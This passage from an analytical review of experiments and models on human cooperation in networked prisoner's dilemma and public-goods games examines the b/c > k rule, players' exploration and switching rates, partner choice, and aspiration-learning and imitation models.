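A player who explores by defecting in the middle of a cluster of cooperators can destroy it. Rand and colleagues counted switches by players whose neighbours had all made the same choice as they had.

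| Player | b/c ≤ k | b/c > k | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator among cooperators switches to defection | 14.1% | 5.1% | 0.010 |
| Defector among defectors switches to cooperation | 15.7% | 17.4% | 0.464 |

Only the cooperators' exploration rate changed reliably. Defectors were more than three times as likely to try cooperation as cooperators were to try defection where the condition held, but the two rates were almost equal where it failed. Hou and colleagues attribute exploration that leans towards cooperation to these experiments, but in the ring games this pattern appeared only when the payoffs were favourable.

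To find out whether cooperation could survive this much switching, Rand and colleagues used a version of the theory in which players copy a neighbour with probability 1 − u and choose at random with probability u. Cooperation then needs

b/c > 2k(1 − u) / (k − √(k² − 4(k − 1)(1 − u)²))

If u is 0, this reduces to b/c > k. A random choice between two options changes a player's choice half the time, so a switching rate of 5.1% means u is 0.102. The formula is exact for k = 2, and for k = 4 it approximates the ring by a similar network. Rand and colleagues report thresholds of 3.35 for k = 2 and 4.99 for k = 4, which match a switching rate of 6%. At u = 0.102, the formula gives 3.21 and 4.84. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the successful combinations exceed both sets of thresholds, with b/c ratios of 4 and 6 for k = 2 and 6 for k = 4.

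The same formula gives the thresholds for the other switching rates.

| Switching rate | b/c needed when k = 2 | b/c needed when k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5.1% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 14.1% | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 10.1 |

If players in the successful combinations had switched 14.1% of the time, the theory would have predicted success only for b/c = 6 with two neighbours. The claim that theory and experiment agree therefore depends on the low rate of 5.1%. Traulsen and colleagues measured a rate of about a quarter, at which the theory would require b/c above 10 for four neighbours. Their experiment used a ratio of 3.

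Rand and colleagues assumed that cooperators and defectors both switch 5.1% of the time, because nobody had worked out the theory for unequal rates. They call this conservative, since defectors who switch add cooperators and sometimes start new clusters. But a lone cooperator among defectors earns less than anyone else on the ring, so frequent switches of this kind make cooperation look unprofitable to players who copy success. The assumption could therefore err in either direction.

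### Earlier experiments under the rule

Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments found no benefit from fixed networks because the experiments' payoffs broke the rule. Two of these studies are *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) and *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012). Both also let some players change their neighbours, but this argument concerns only their fixed networks.

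Some of these games have no single b and c. For them, Rand and colleagues use a general ratio,

(R + T − P − S) / (P + T − R − S)

where R is what each player earns when both cooperate, P is what each earns when both defect, and T and S are what the defector and the cooperator earn when they meet. It equals b/c whenever a game has a b and a c. In Wang's game R was 4, T was 7, P was 1 and S was −1, so the ratio is 11/5, or 2.2.

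| Fixed-network experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Neighbours' earnings shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, 2011 | 2 | 3.25 on average | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | No |
| *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* | 5.67 | 8 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.2 | 5 | No |

All six fail the condition, although Cassar's game sits exactly on the boundary. (The figure for Suri and Watts seems to leave out one neighbour. A contributor gives up 0.6 per point and five neighbours gain 0.4 each, which makes 3.33, still well below 5.)

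These results fit the rule, but they would also fit if fixed networks never helped human players. Only experiments that meet the condition can distinguish the two ideas, and apart from the ring games, most of those have not supported the rule.

### Experiments that met the condition and still failed

The largest hard case is an experiment in Zaragoza, reported by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues in 2012, in which high-school students played a prisoner's dilemma on two networks. One was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. In the other, players had 3.13 neighbours on average, but some had many more than others. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 5.67, well above the average number of neighbours in both networks, yet Rand and colleagues report that cooperation wasn't stable. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* reports that the games lasted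 50 to 70 rounds, so clusters had time to form. Cooperation was also similar on the two networks, which contradicts models in which a few well-connected cooperators sustain cooperation.

One of Rand and colleagues' two replies is that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations. That count is statistically correct, but it understates the evidence from the experiment. Influence passes from neighbour to neighbour, so distant parts of such a large grid evolve almost separately for many rounds. A single grid of 625 students therefore gives clusters far more separate chances to form than a ring of 24.

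Rand and colleagues also reply that high-school students may have experimented more than older players. By the formula above, a ratio of 5.67 with four neighbours can tolerate a switching rate of nearly 10%, so this reply saves the rule only if the students switched more often than that. Rates in other experiments make this plausible, but nobody has reported the students' rate.

Kirchkamp and Nagel's experiment is easier to discount. One of its networks met the condition, with b/c = 5 and k = 4, but the players didn't know the payoffs and could learn them only by trying choices and seeing the results. A ratio of 5 allows a switching rate of only about 6%, and players who don't know the payoffs will probably switch more often than that.

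A later experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts in Brussels fits the rule less well. Its payoffs give a ratio of 5, again with four neighbours. Players knew the payoffs, and some also saw their neighbours' earnings, but cooperation still fell early on and did not recover. Exploration may again be the reason, because players switched 29% of the time even when a neighbour had earned the same as they had. That rate covers all neighbourhoods, not only uniform ones, but it is far above 6%. The experiment had no reshuffled groups, so cooperation might have fallen even further without the fixed grid.

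The evidence for the rule b/c > k consists of three successful combinations and one laboratory treatment from a single team. Exploration can explain the failures elsewhere, but then the rule is of limited use on its own, because an experimenter also has to know the switching rate, which depends on the players and can't be worked out from the payoff table.

There is less support for the idea that people cooperate as long as they break even. In the Madrid game of *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, cooperating could never leave a player worse off than if everyone defected, so players content to break even should always have cooperated, but cooperation settled near 20%.

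### Did the payoffs change the switching?

The experimenters set the payoffs in each session, so the differences in overall cooperation on the rings are very probably effects of the game. It is less certain that the game caused the differences in switching rates, because those rates come only from players whose neighbours all made the same choice, and nobody assigned players to such neighbourhoods.

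Suppose that half of players are steady and defect 2% of the time when everyone around them cooperates, while the other half are restless and defect 26% of the time. The average defection rate is 14% at the start. Restless players break up their own clusters, so the clusters that last contain mostly steady players. If seven in eight players in those clusters are steady, the average there is 5%. The average falls without anyone changing their behaviour, and both values are almost exactly the rates that Rand and colleagues measured.

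Timing could have the same effect. In games where cooperation decays, uniformly cooperative neighbourhoods occur mostly in the early rounds, when people switch most, but in games where clusters of cooperators survive, many occur later, when people switch less.

Even if the game did change people's behaviour, the reason may be simpler than the rule implies. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns k(b − 10) and could earn kb by defecting. Whatever the value of k, the relative gain is 100% when b/c is 2, 33% when b/c is 4, and 20% when b/c is 6. All the combinations with b/c = 2 fall on the unfavourable side, so cooperators there may have defected more because defecting doubled their pay. Rand and colleagues' comparison of switching rates doesn't separate this effect from the effect of meeting the condition.

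This would also explain why defectors' switching hardly changed. A defector among defectors earns nothing, whatever the benefit b, and trying cooperation costs 10k points. In the online game, that was only 2 to 6 cents.

Defectors switched at about the same rate whether b was high or low, which is mild evidence against the idea that they switch to invite their neighbours to cooperate. A successful invitation is worth more when b is high, so defectors with this motive should have switched more often then. They did, but the difference was only 1.7 percentage points and could easily be chance.

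Rand and colleagues suggest that Traulsen's players switched so often because they correctly judged their game to be unfavourable to cooperation, but that can be only part of the reason. On the unfavourable rings, cooperators defected 14.1% of the time, half the 28% in Traulsen's experiment. That gap is as large as any difference the payoffs produced on the rings, though Traulsen's figure rests on only 45 cases.

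### Letting players change their neighbours

Reshuffling players' neighbours every round made no significant difference to spontaneous switching in Traulsen's data, according to Grujić and colleagues. Rand's team did not report switching rates for their reshuffled rings.

In the 2011 experiment, whose data Jordan and colleagues later used to study contagion, some players could form and cut links. Cooperation declined on the fixed networks and when 10% of pairs could change their link after each round, but held steady when 30% could. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form links with cooperators, so cooperating brought more partners.

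Jordan's fitted formulas allow an estimate of how often a defector would cooperate next when all four neighbours had defected.

| Round | Fixed network | 30% of pairs can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 6 | 14% | 9% |

This is consistent with Jordan and colleagues' suggestion that players cooperate early to attract partners. But the formulas are based on only about 400 and 300 decisions, so the gaps between the columns may be noise. The fall from 31% to 9% is more reliable.

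These switches would count as spontaneous under the usual definition, but few of them may be attempts to learn the payoff from cooperating. A defector who cooperates among defectors may be trying to show strangers a willingness to cooperate, or to repair the damage done by defecting. The Harvard Crimson (2011) reported that players who had refused to give were twice as eager to cooperate after others had excluded them. Exclusion was not random, so some of that eagerness may reflect differences between the players who were excluded and those who were not.

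### Too much choice, and too little

In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) varied the share of pairs that could change their ties each round, testing nine rates from 0% to 100%. They ran ten sessions at each rate, with 1,529 people in all, and used the same payoffs as in the 2011 game. Cooperation began at about 65% and held up best when 70% of pairs could change their ties.

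Cooperation failed both when links changed slowly and when every pair could change its link every round. When links changed slowly, players collected as many as they could, including links to defectors, and cooperators surrounded by defectors stopped cooperating. When every pair could change every round, defectors formed links with cooperators faster than cooperators could cut them. Cooperators cut more links with defectors than defectors formed with them only when 70% to 90% of pairs could change each round.

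In the 2011 experiment, 30% was enough to sustain cooperation, but here cooperation fell at 30%. The length of the games may explain the difference, because cooperation that looks steady over five or ten rounds can still be declining. The earlier games had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so they lasted five rounds on average, while Shirado's lasted 15.

Shirado and colleagues also fitted curves for how players switched, pooling all nine rates. From their coefficients, the chance that a cooperator defects is

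1 / (1 + exp(4.94m − 2.06))

where m is the share of neighbours who cooperated. If all of them did, this gives 5%. The corresponding curve for defectors gives a 10% chance of cooperating when no neighbour did.

The 5% is surprising because the rule calls for b/c to exceed k, and here b/c was 2 while players had about ten neighbours once the networks had filled up. Even so, cooperators surrounded by cooperators kept cooperating as reliably as on the best of Rand's rings. Low exploration therefore does not require a ratio above k, and may depend instead on being in a neighbourhood that has stayed cooperative, for whatever reason. The figures are not strictly comparable, though. Shirado's model estimates a typical player, which gives more extreme percentages than averaging over everyone, and the end of a fitted curve is less reliable than a direct count.

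### Choosing partners freely

In both of those designs, the computer decided which pairs could change. Wang and colleagues let players choose whom to approach and whom to drop, and only new links needed the other player's consent. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds. Depending on the treatment, each player could change up to one, three or five links after every round, every third round or every sixth round.

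Letting players change links at least once every three rounds raised cooperation significantly. It stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed as the end approached. Players rarely punished defectors by cutting links. Only 10% of link changes were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the link proposals they got from defectors.

Wang and colleagues traced this tolerance to the payoffs. A cooperator lost 1 point from a link to a defector and earned 4 from a link to another cooperator, so players with a limited number of changes gained more by adding a cooperator than by dropping a defector. In a second set of games, they raised the loss from facing a defector to 5 points and made two defectors lose 1 point each instead of gaining 1. Deletions rose to 22% of changes. In seven of the nine games where players could change links, cooperation exceeded 90% in nine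 of the 12 rounds.

The new payoffs were only slightly better for cooperation by the general ratio, at 2.4 against 2.2, which should have made little difference on a fixed network. When players can leave, however, what matters is whether a link is worth having at all, and the new payoffs changed that.

Wang and colleagues did not report spontaneous switches, but the cooperation levels they reported limit how often cooperators could have switched to defection for any reason. For cooperation to hold at 90%, as many players must return to it each round as leave it. Out of every 100 players, at most 10 of the 90 cooperators (11%) could switch to defection each round, even if every defector returned to cooperation in the next. If only half returned, the figure would be under 6%.

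Experience may be one reason for such low rates. Only 108 people played in the 94 games, an average of about 21 games each, so most had little left to learn by experimenting. Cooperation collapsed at the end, which suggests that many already knew defecting earned more and were waiting until losing partners no longer mattered.

Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, point out that earlier partner-choice results have two possible explanations. Egoists may cooperate to win and keep profitable partners, or people who are already generous may find one another. The difference matters for exploration because an egoist who switches to cooperation benefits only if others see it, while a generous player doesn't need to benefit in order to switch.

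Being able to move is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty spaces and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as cooperators at the edges lost patience with being cheated. Moving away from a bad neighbour on a grid means leaving the good ones too, whereas cutting a link removes only the bad neighbour.

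### Choosing where to give

In *Freedom of choice adds value to public goods*, Shi, Romić and colleagues (2020) kept each player's neighbours fixed. Their 596 students in Kunming played on three networks, and each student belonged to several public-goods games at once, one centred on themselves and one on each neighbour. Some players could only decide whether to contribute, and the computer split their contribution equally among the games. Others could also choose how much went to each game.

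About 50% of the first group contributed in the first round, compared with over 80% of the second. Nobody had seen a result yet, so neither learning nor imitation can have caused the gap. The wider choice itself must have made contributing more attractive.

The gap persisted among players whose neighbours had all contributed nothing in the previous round. Of these players, 50% to 60% contributed in the next round when they could direct their money, against 30% to 40% when they could not. These figures include players who had also contributed in the previous round, so they don't measure how often people spontaneously switched to contributing. They show that people's willingness to give when none of their neighbours are giving depends on whether they can direct their money.

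Players with this freedom also contributed about one more point to a game for every two extra points it had returned in the last round. This looks like payoff-based learning, but past returns explained only 8% of the variation in contributions.

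## Can one model explain exploration and imitation together?

Hou and colleagues built a model in which players sometimes copy their neighbours and sometimes try the opposite choice to see what it earns. The model roughly reproduces several experimental patterns, but they did not fit it to individual choices. A simpler account, in which players repeat whatever has satisfied them and never look at their neighbours, explains some of the same patterns and one that the combined model seems to get wrong.

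### Exploration as random choice

The usual way to add exploration to an evolutionary model is to have players occasionally choose at random. Hou and colleagues cite *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009) as an example. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* gives the standard equations for a population in which anyone can meet anyone. At each step, one player either switches to the other choice, with probability μ, or considers copying a random person under the Fermi rule. If x is the share of cooperators in a large population, the expected change in x is proportional to

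(1 − μ) × x(1 − x) × tanh(βΔ/2) + μ(1 − 2x)

Here Δ is cooperators' earnings minus defectors', and β sets how strongly earnings matter. The first part describes copying, and its tanh term lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when defectors earn more. The second part describes exploration, which pulls cooperation towards one half because when cooperators are rare, there are more defectors who might switch.

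If μ is 25%, about the switching rate Traulsen measured, and defectors earn so much more than cooperators that the tanh term is close to −1, the two parts cancel when 23% of players cooperate. Random exploration can therefore explain why cooperation on the grids settled at 20% to 30% instead of disappearing.

This model can't explain why exploration would depend on the game or on the player's current choice, because its cooperators and defectors explore equally often whatever the payoffs. But on Rand's rings where b/c exceeded k, defectors explored far more often than cooperators. The model's random explorers also ignore the result of what they try, whereas black-box players were more likely to undo a change if they then earned less.

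Replacing imitation with reasoning about one's own payoffs doesn't solve the problem. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026), players compare the payoffs of their own possible actions and sometimes act at random. In a linear public-goods game, the gain from switching is the same whatever the others do, so in the long run each player's choice is statistically independent of everyone else's. These players would never show conditional cooperation.

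*Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2023) lets the exploration rate evolve. In symmetric games between two players with two choices, the rate often fell, even though a higher one could have been better for the population. The paper leaves public-goods games for later work, but if they worked the same way, the high switching rates in the laboratory would be harder to explain as a useful habit.

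### Trying a choice and comparing earnings

Hou and colleagues treat exploration as a deliberate trial. Each player in their model has k neighbours. A player with n cooperating neighbours earns bn by defecting and bn − ck by cooperating. At each time step, the computer picks one player at random to make a decision.

1. With probability 1 − P, the player copies. They convert each neighbour's earnings into a score, 1 − ω + ω × earnings, and cooperate with a probability equal to the cooperating neighbours' share of the total score.
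2. With probability P, the player explores instead. They reverse their choice and keep to it for T time steps, while their neighbours go on making decisions.
3. At the end of the trial, the player compares what they earned during it with what they earned before. They keep the new choice if it earned more and otherwise go back.
4. If the computer picks the player again before the trial ends, the player abandons it and decides afresh.

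Hou and colleagues mostly keep ω close to zero, so neighbours' earnings hardly affect copying. Suppose ω is 0.01 and a player has two cooperating neighbours who earn 6 each and two defecting neighbours who earn 10 each. The player cooperates with probability 2.10/4.28, or 49%, close to the 50% expected from the number of cooperating neighbours alone. Hou and colleagues call this herd mentality, but it is closer to copying one neighbour at random. If three of four neighbours cooperate, the player cooperates about 75% of the time, whereas someone who wanted to be with the majority would nearly always cooperate.

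For example, if k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 10, and a cooperator in the same position earns 6. Each then tries the other choice and judges it by the payoff at the end of the trial.

| Cooperating neighbours at the end | Defector tries cooperation (earned 10 before) | Cooperator tries defection (earned 6 before) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, goes back | 5, goes back |
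| 2 | 6, goes back | 10, keeps defecting |
| 3 | 11, keeps cooperating | 15, keeps defecting |

The defector loses 4 by switching, and one more cooperating neighbour brings in 5. In general, a switch to cooperation costs ck and each convert is worth b, so a single convert is enough exactly when b > ck, or b/c > k. If b were 3, the defector would earn 6 before the trial, 2 just after switching and 5 with one convert, so it would need two converts to keep cooperating.

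A player who switches to cooperation makes neighbours more likely to cooperate too. If a neighbour copies at random, the player's switch raises that neighbour's probability of cooperating by 1/k. Once all k neighbours have copied once, the player has gained one cooperating neighbour on average, worth b, for a cost of ck. A long enough trial of cooperation therefore yields a net gain on average if b/c > k, whereas in a short trial the player sees mainly the cost. This calculation ignores the neighbours' own trials and any influence that travels further.

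Hou and colleagues' simulations follow this logic. Cooperation nearly vanished when trials were short and rose as they lengthened. When players cared mostly about what they earned at the end, the b/c ratio needed for cooperation fell to nearly k. Raising P, the chance of exploring, made cooperation harder to sustain.

Two details make the lesson harder to learn than this suggests. If the player judges a trial by its average earnings instead of its final earnings, the convert has to arrive early. In the example with b = 5, the average exceeds 10 only if the third cooperator is present for more than four fifths of the trial. Long trials are also often interrupted. With N players, a trial lasts T steps without interruption with probability (1 − 1/N)^T, which is only about 37% when T equals N, so that each neighbour decides once on average.

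### Which way do trials lean?

The model's predictions for spontaneous switches depend heavily on the payoffs. Suppose again that k is 4 and c is 1, that each neighbour copies someone at random once during the trial, and that everyone else nearby makes the choice the player made before the trial. Each neighbour then has a 25% chance of adopting the player's new choice. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and the probability that at least two do is 26%.

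| Trial that ends with the player keeping the new choice | b = 5 | b = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defector among defectors tries cooperation | 68% | 26% |
| Cooperator among cooperators tries defection | 32% | 74% |

When b is 5, a defector who tries cooperating needs one neighbour to follow for the switch to last, and a cooperator who tries defecting goes back after one neighbour stops cooperating. When b is 3, each needs two neighbours to change. A higher b should therefore make lasting switches to cooperation more common and lasting switches to defection rarer, by the same amount in this simplified case.

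Hou and colleagues say that Rand's data show both changes and that their model reproduces them. Only the second change is clear in the data, because defectors' rate of trying cooperation hardly moved.

The comparison is also between different quantities. In the basic model, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to begin a trial and differ only in deciding whether to go back. If a trial lasts at least a round, experimenters record its beginning as a switch, so these first switches should be equally common in both directions.

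### How well the model fits the other evidence

At b/c = 6 and k = 4, cooperators in the model explore more than defectors when trials are short and less when trials are long. Hou and colleagues match the first result to Traulsen's experiment and the second to Rand's, but Traulsen's data don't show that cooperators explored more, and b/c in that experiment was only 3. The model fits the experiment better at the correct ratio, because it predicts that cooperation will fail at b/c = 3 with four neighbours, whether trials are short or long.

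Their explanation of moody conditional cooperation is more interesting. Copying makes everyone more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours do. Trials strengthen this link for cooperators, who see cooperating neighbours as a sign that their own choice is working. Trials weaken it for defectors, who keep defecting because they see that it hasn't stopped their neighbours from cooperating. As the number of cooperating neighbours grows, the chance of cooperating therefore rises steeply for cooperators and gradually for defectors. However, the laboratory results for defectors range from a slight fall to a clear rise, and a prediction that the link is merely weaker for them is hard to contradict.

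Hou and colleagues also repeated Kirchkamp and Nagel's analysis on simulated players. The coefficient for a player's own earnings was nearly four times that for neighbours' earnings when ω was low, and a little over twice as large when ω was higher. Real players had also responded more to their own earnings than to their neighbours'. This similarity is weak support for the model, because the simulated players judge trials by their own earnings and, when ω is small, barely take account of anyone else's.

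The larger limitation is that none of these comparisons fits the model to data. Hou and colleagues argue that reproducing particular experiments may not be meaningful, partly because simulated players decide one at a time while laboratory players all decide at once. Trial lengths in the model therefore have to be converted into experimental rounds, and Hou and colleagues don't fix the scale. Because trial length also determines which way exploration leans, the model can be made to match either direction once the results are known.

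Their final proposal is that people explore less when they are doing well. This would protect clusters of cooperators, who earn a lot, and break up clusters of defectors, who earn little. Hou and colleagues report that with long trials it can reduce the b/c ratio needed for cooperation to less than half of k. But the manuscript prints the formula

P = P₀ × n/k

which rises with the number of cooperating neighbours n. With P₀ at 5%, a player among four cooperators would explore 5% of the time and a player among four defectors never would, the opposite of what the text describes. The intended formula is probably P₀ × (1 − n/k). Hou and colleagues have published their code, so anyone can check which version produced the results.

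The idea has some experimental support. On the favourable rings, players who were earning the most explored the least. In the black boxes, players were somewhat more likely to change their contribution after their earnings fell.

### Repeating whatever was good enough

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated players who don't copy or compare choices at all. Each player has a probability p of cooperating and an aspiration level A, the earnings per neighbour that they consider good enough. After each round, they calculate

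s = tanh(β(r − A))

where r is their average earnings per neighbour and β is their sensitivity to earnings. A positive s means satisfaction, and the player becomes more likely to repeat the last choice. A negative s makes repeating it less likely. For example, a satisfied cooperator's p rises to p + (1 − p)s, and a satisfied defector's falls to p − ps. Players then do the opposite of what they intended 20% of the time.

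Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. In this example, a player on a grid has p = 0.5, A = 0.5 and β = 0.4.

| Cooperating neighbours, out of four | Chance of cooperating next, after cooperating | Chance of cooperating next, after defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 61% | 27% |
| 4 | 73% | 22% |

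This is moody conditional cooperation, even though the player doesn't know what the neighbours did. Cooperating neighbours raise a player's earnings, which makes a cooperator keep cooperating and a defector keep defecting. The defectors' line was flatter in the full simulations because most players who have just defected already have a low p.

Cooperation in these simulations fell from 50% over the first 20 or so rounds and then levelled off. The moody pattern appeared on a grid, on a random network and in a group of five, which fits the many experiments in which the network made no difference. It also persisted when half the players always defected. The pattern needs an aspiration between 0 and 1, so that players are content with mutual defection but not with being exploited. With an aspiration of 2, players surrounded by defectors cooperated more after defecting than after cooperating,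 contrary to the experiments.

Ezaki and colleagues also weaken an earlier result. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* found that reinforcement learning reproduces the moody pattern, but its simulated players already used a rule based on how many neighbours had cooperated and learned only the rule's parameters. Ezaki and colleagues show that this rule produces the pattern whenever cooperation survives at all.

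Ezaki and colleagues' model may also explain why payoffs changed only one of the two switching rates on Rand's rings. A higher b raises what a cooperator earns among cooperators, so these cooperators should defect less often, but it does not raise what a defector earns among defectors. Ezaki and colleagues did not simulate the rings, and their 20% error rate would have to be much lower to fit them, since cooperators in clusters there seldom defected. Defectors' earlier earnings also depend on b, which could make the predicted difference less clear.

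### Fitting the accounts to students' choices

In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) fitted competing models to real decisions. At Hokkaido University, 200 students played 20 rounds of a two-choice game and 20 rounds of a public-goods game in groups of four, without a network. Half kept the same groupmates and half got new ones every round. Each treatment provided 1,900 decisions per game.

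The table compares four models by the Akaike information criterion, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable. In the last column's model, players keep a running score for each choice, based on what it has earned them.

| Game and groups | Conditional cooperation | Moody conditional cooperation | Aspiration learning | Running scores |
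| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-choice, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Two-choice, reshuffled | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, reshuffled | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

The learning models fit best in three of the four rows, and the moody rule fits best in fixed public-goods groups. The differences in fit were modest. In the two-choice game, the learning models had mean squared errors of 0.13 to 0.16, and the moody rule had errors of 0.16 to 0.18. Always predicting a 50% chance of cooperation would give an error of 0.25.

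Horita and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may be a major cause of moody behaviour. But the aspiration levels they estimated were below the lowest possible payoff, so every outcome satisfied the fitted players and reinforced whatever they had just chosen, which is close to plain habit. Such a model gradually learns that one student usually cooperates and another usually defects, while the conditional-cooperation rules use only the previous round. Some of the learning models' advantage may therefore come from stable differences between people. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulations, the moody pattern mostly disappeared when aspirations were this low.

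The students' behaviour also differed somewhat from behaviour on the grids. In fixed groups, players who had just defected were more likely to cooperate when more of their groupmates had cooperated, whereas a satisfied defector should be less likely to. Horita and colleagues report that simulations of the fitted models still matched the data, probably because players in a fixed group become more or less cooperative together, so a player with cooperative groupmates tends to have a high p too.

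The same finding bears on the dispute about defectors in network experiments. Jordan's team suggested that defectors ignore cooperating neighbours when they can see that those neighbours earned less. The students in Horita's experiment saw everyone's earnings and still responded to others' cooperation, but they played in groups, where nobody has neighbours of their own.

Under directional learning, players keep moving their contribution in whichever direction has just raised their payoff, much like the directional bias in the black-box studies. This rule fitted the public-goods data worse than all four models in the table. The result conflicts with earlier support for the rule, and Horita and colleagues think this is mainly because the earlier researchers used regressions instead of comparing fitted models.

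### Conformity and changing links

Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, combine two kinds of imitation. A player looks at one random neighbour and copies that neighbour's choice with probability

α × (earnings gap as a share of the largest possible gap) + (1 − α) × (share of the neighbourhood making that choice)

The first term is zero unless the neighbour earned more. Suppose a defector with α = 0.5 looks at a cooperator, and three of the five people in the neighbourhood (the defector and four neighbours) cooperate. The chance of copying is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, if the cooperator earned less, and 80% if the cooperator earned more by the largest possible margin.

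Each of 1,000 simulated players had their own α. Conformity raised cooperation on a ring-shaped lattice, made little difference on a small-world network and lowered cooperation on a network with a few highly connected hubs. Hubs can spread cooperation because they earn a lot, but a conforming hub also follows its many less-connected neighbours.

This rule contains no exploration. A player whose neighbours all make the same choice as they do never changes, because they have nothing else to copy, whereas real players in that position changed between 5% and 28% of the time. Manfredi and colleagues also assume the values of α instead of estimating them. Estimates from people suggest that the weight on conformity should be small. Watson and colleagues found only a weak effect for copying the highest earner, and less support for following the average.

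Ando and colleagues did fit a model to human players, but it explains their links and takes their choices as given. For each pair of players, it estimates the chance that a missing link forms and the chance that an existing one lasts. Six players have 15 possible links and 32,768 possible networks, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. The table uses the estimates for two players of equal wealth with no neighbour in common.

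| Pair | Missing link forms | Existing link lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cooperator, one defector | 20% | 84% |
| Two cooperators | 43% | 97% |

Links were also less likely to form or last between players with very different wealth. Cooperators in these 20 games could therefore end up next to each other even if nobody copied anyone. A model of imitation that ignored the changing links would attribute some of this clustering to copying. Combining Ando's model of links with a model of choices would avoid this mistake.

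### Data that would separate the accounts

The accounts make different predictions for players in uniform neighbourhoods when the benefit b rises and the number of neighbours stays the same.

| Account | Cooperators switch to defection | Defectors switch to cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random exploration | No change | No change |
| Trial and comparison (Hou), lasting switches | Less often | More often |
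| Aspiration learning (Ezaki) | Less often | Little or no change |
| Conformity without exploration (Manfredi) | Never | Never |
| Rand's rings | Less often | No detectable change |

Aspiration learning fits Rand's results best, but those results pool games with different numbers of neighbours. Analysing the games separately would be a sharper test. At a b/c ratio of 4, trials should favour cooperation with two neighbours and defection with six, because cooperating costs more with six. Aspiration learners who judge their earnings per neighbour should switch equally often in both cases. The existing data may include too few uniform neighbourhoods to tell, so this test probably needs more sessions.

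A second test is to look at what players do after they switch from defecting to cooperating. A player who compares earnings before and after the switch should go back to defecting if they fell from 10 to 6, but keep cooperating if they rose from 4 to 6. An aspiration learner with a fixed standard should react to the 6 in the same way in both cases. Experimenters could use computer-controlled neighbours to set these earnings, so that the two groups of players differ only in what they remember earning before the switch.

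Hiding neighbours' choices while still showing players their own earnings would test how much copying matters. Aspiration learners would behave as before, but conformists would have nothing to follow. Burton-Chellew and Guérin made a similar comparison in Lausanne, where showing players their groupmates' choices as well as their own earnings made no detectable difference. That favours learning from earnings, but the players were in groups of four, and no experiment has yet compared players who can and cannot see their neighbours' choices on the same network design.
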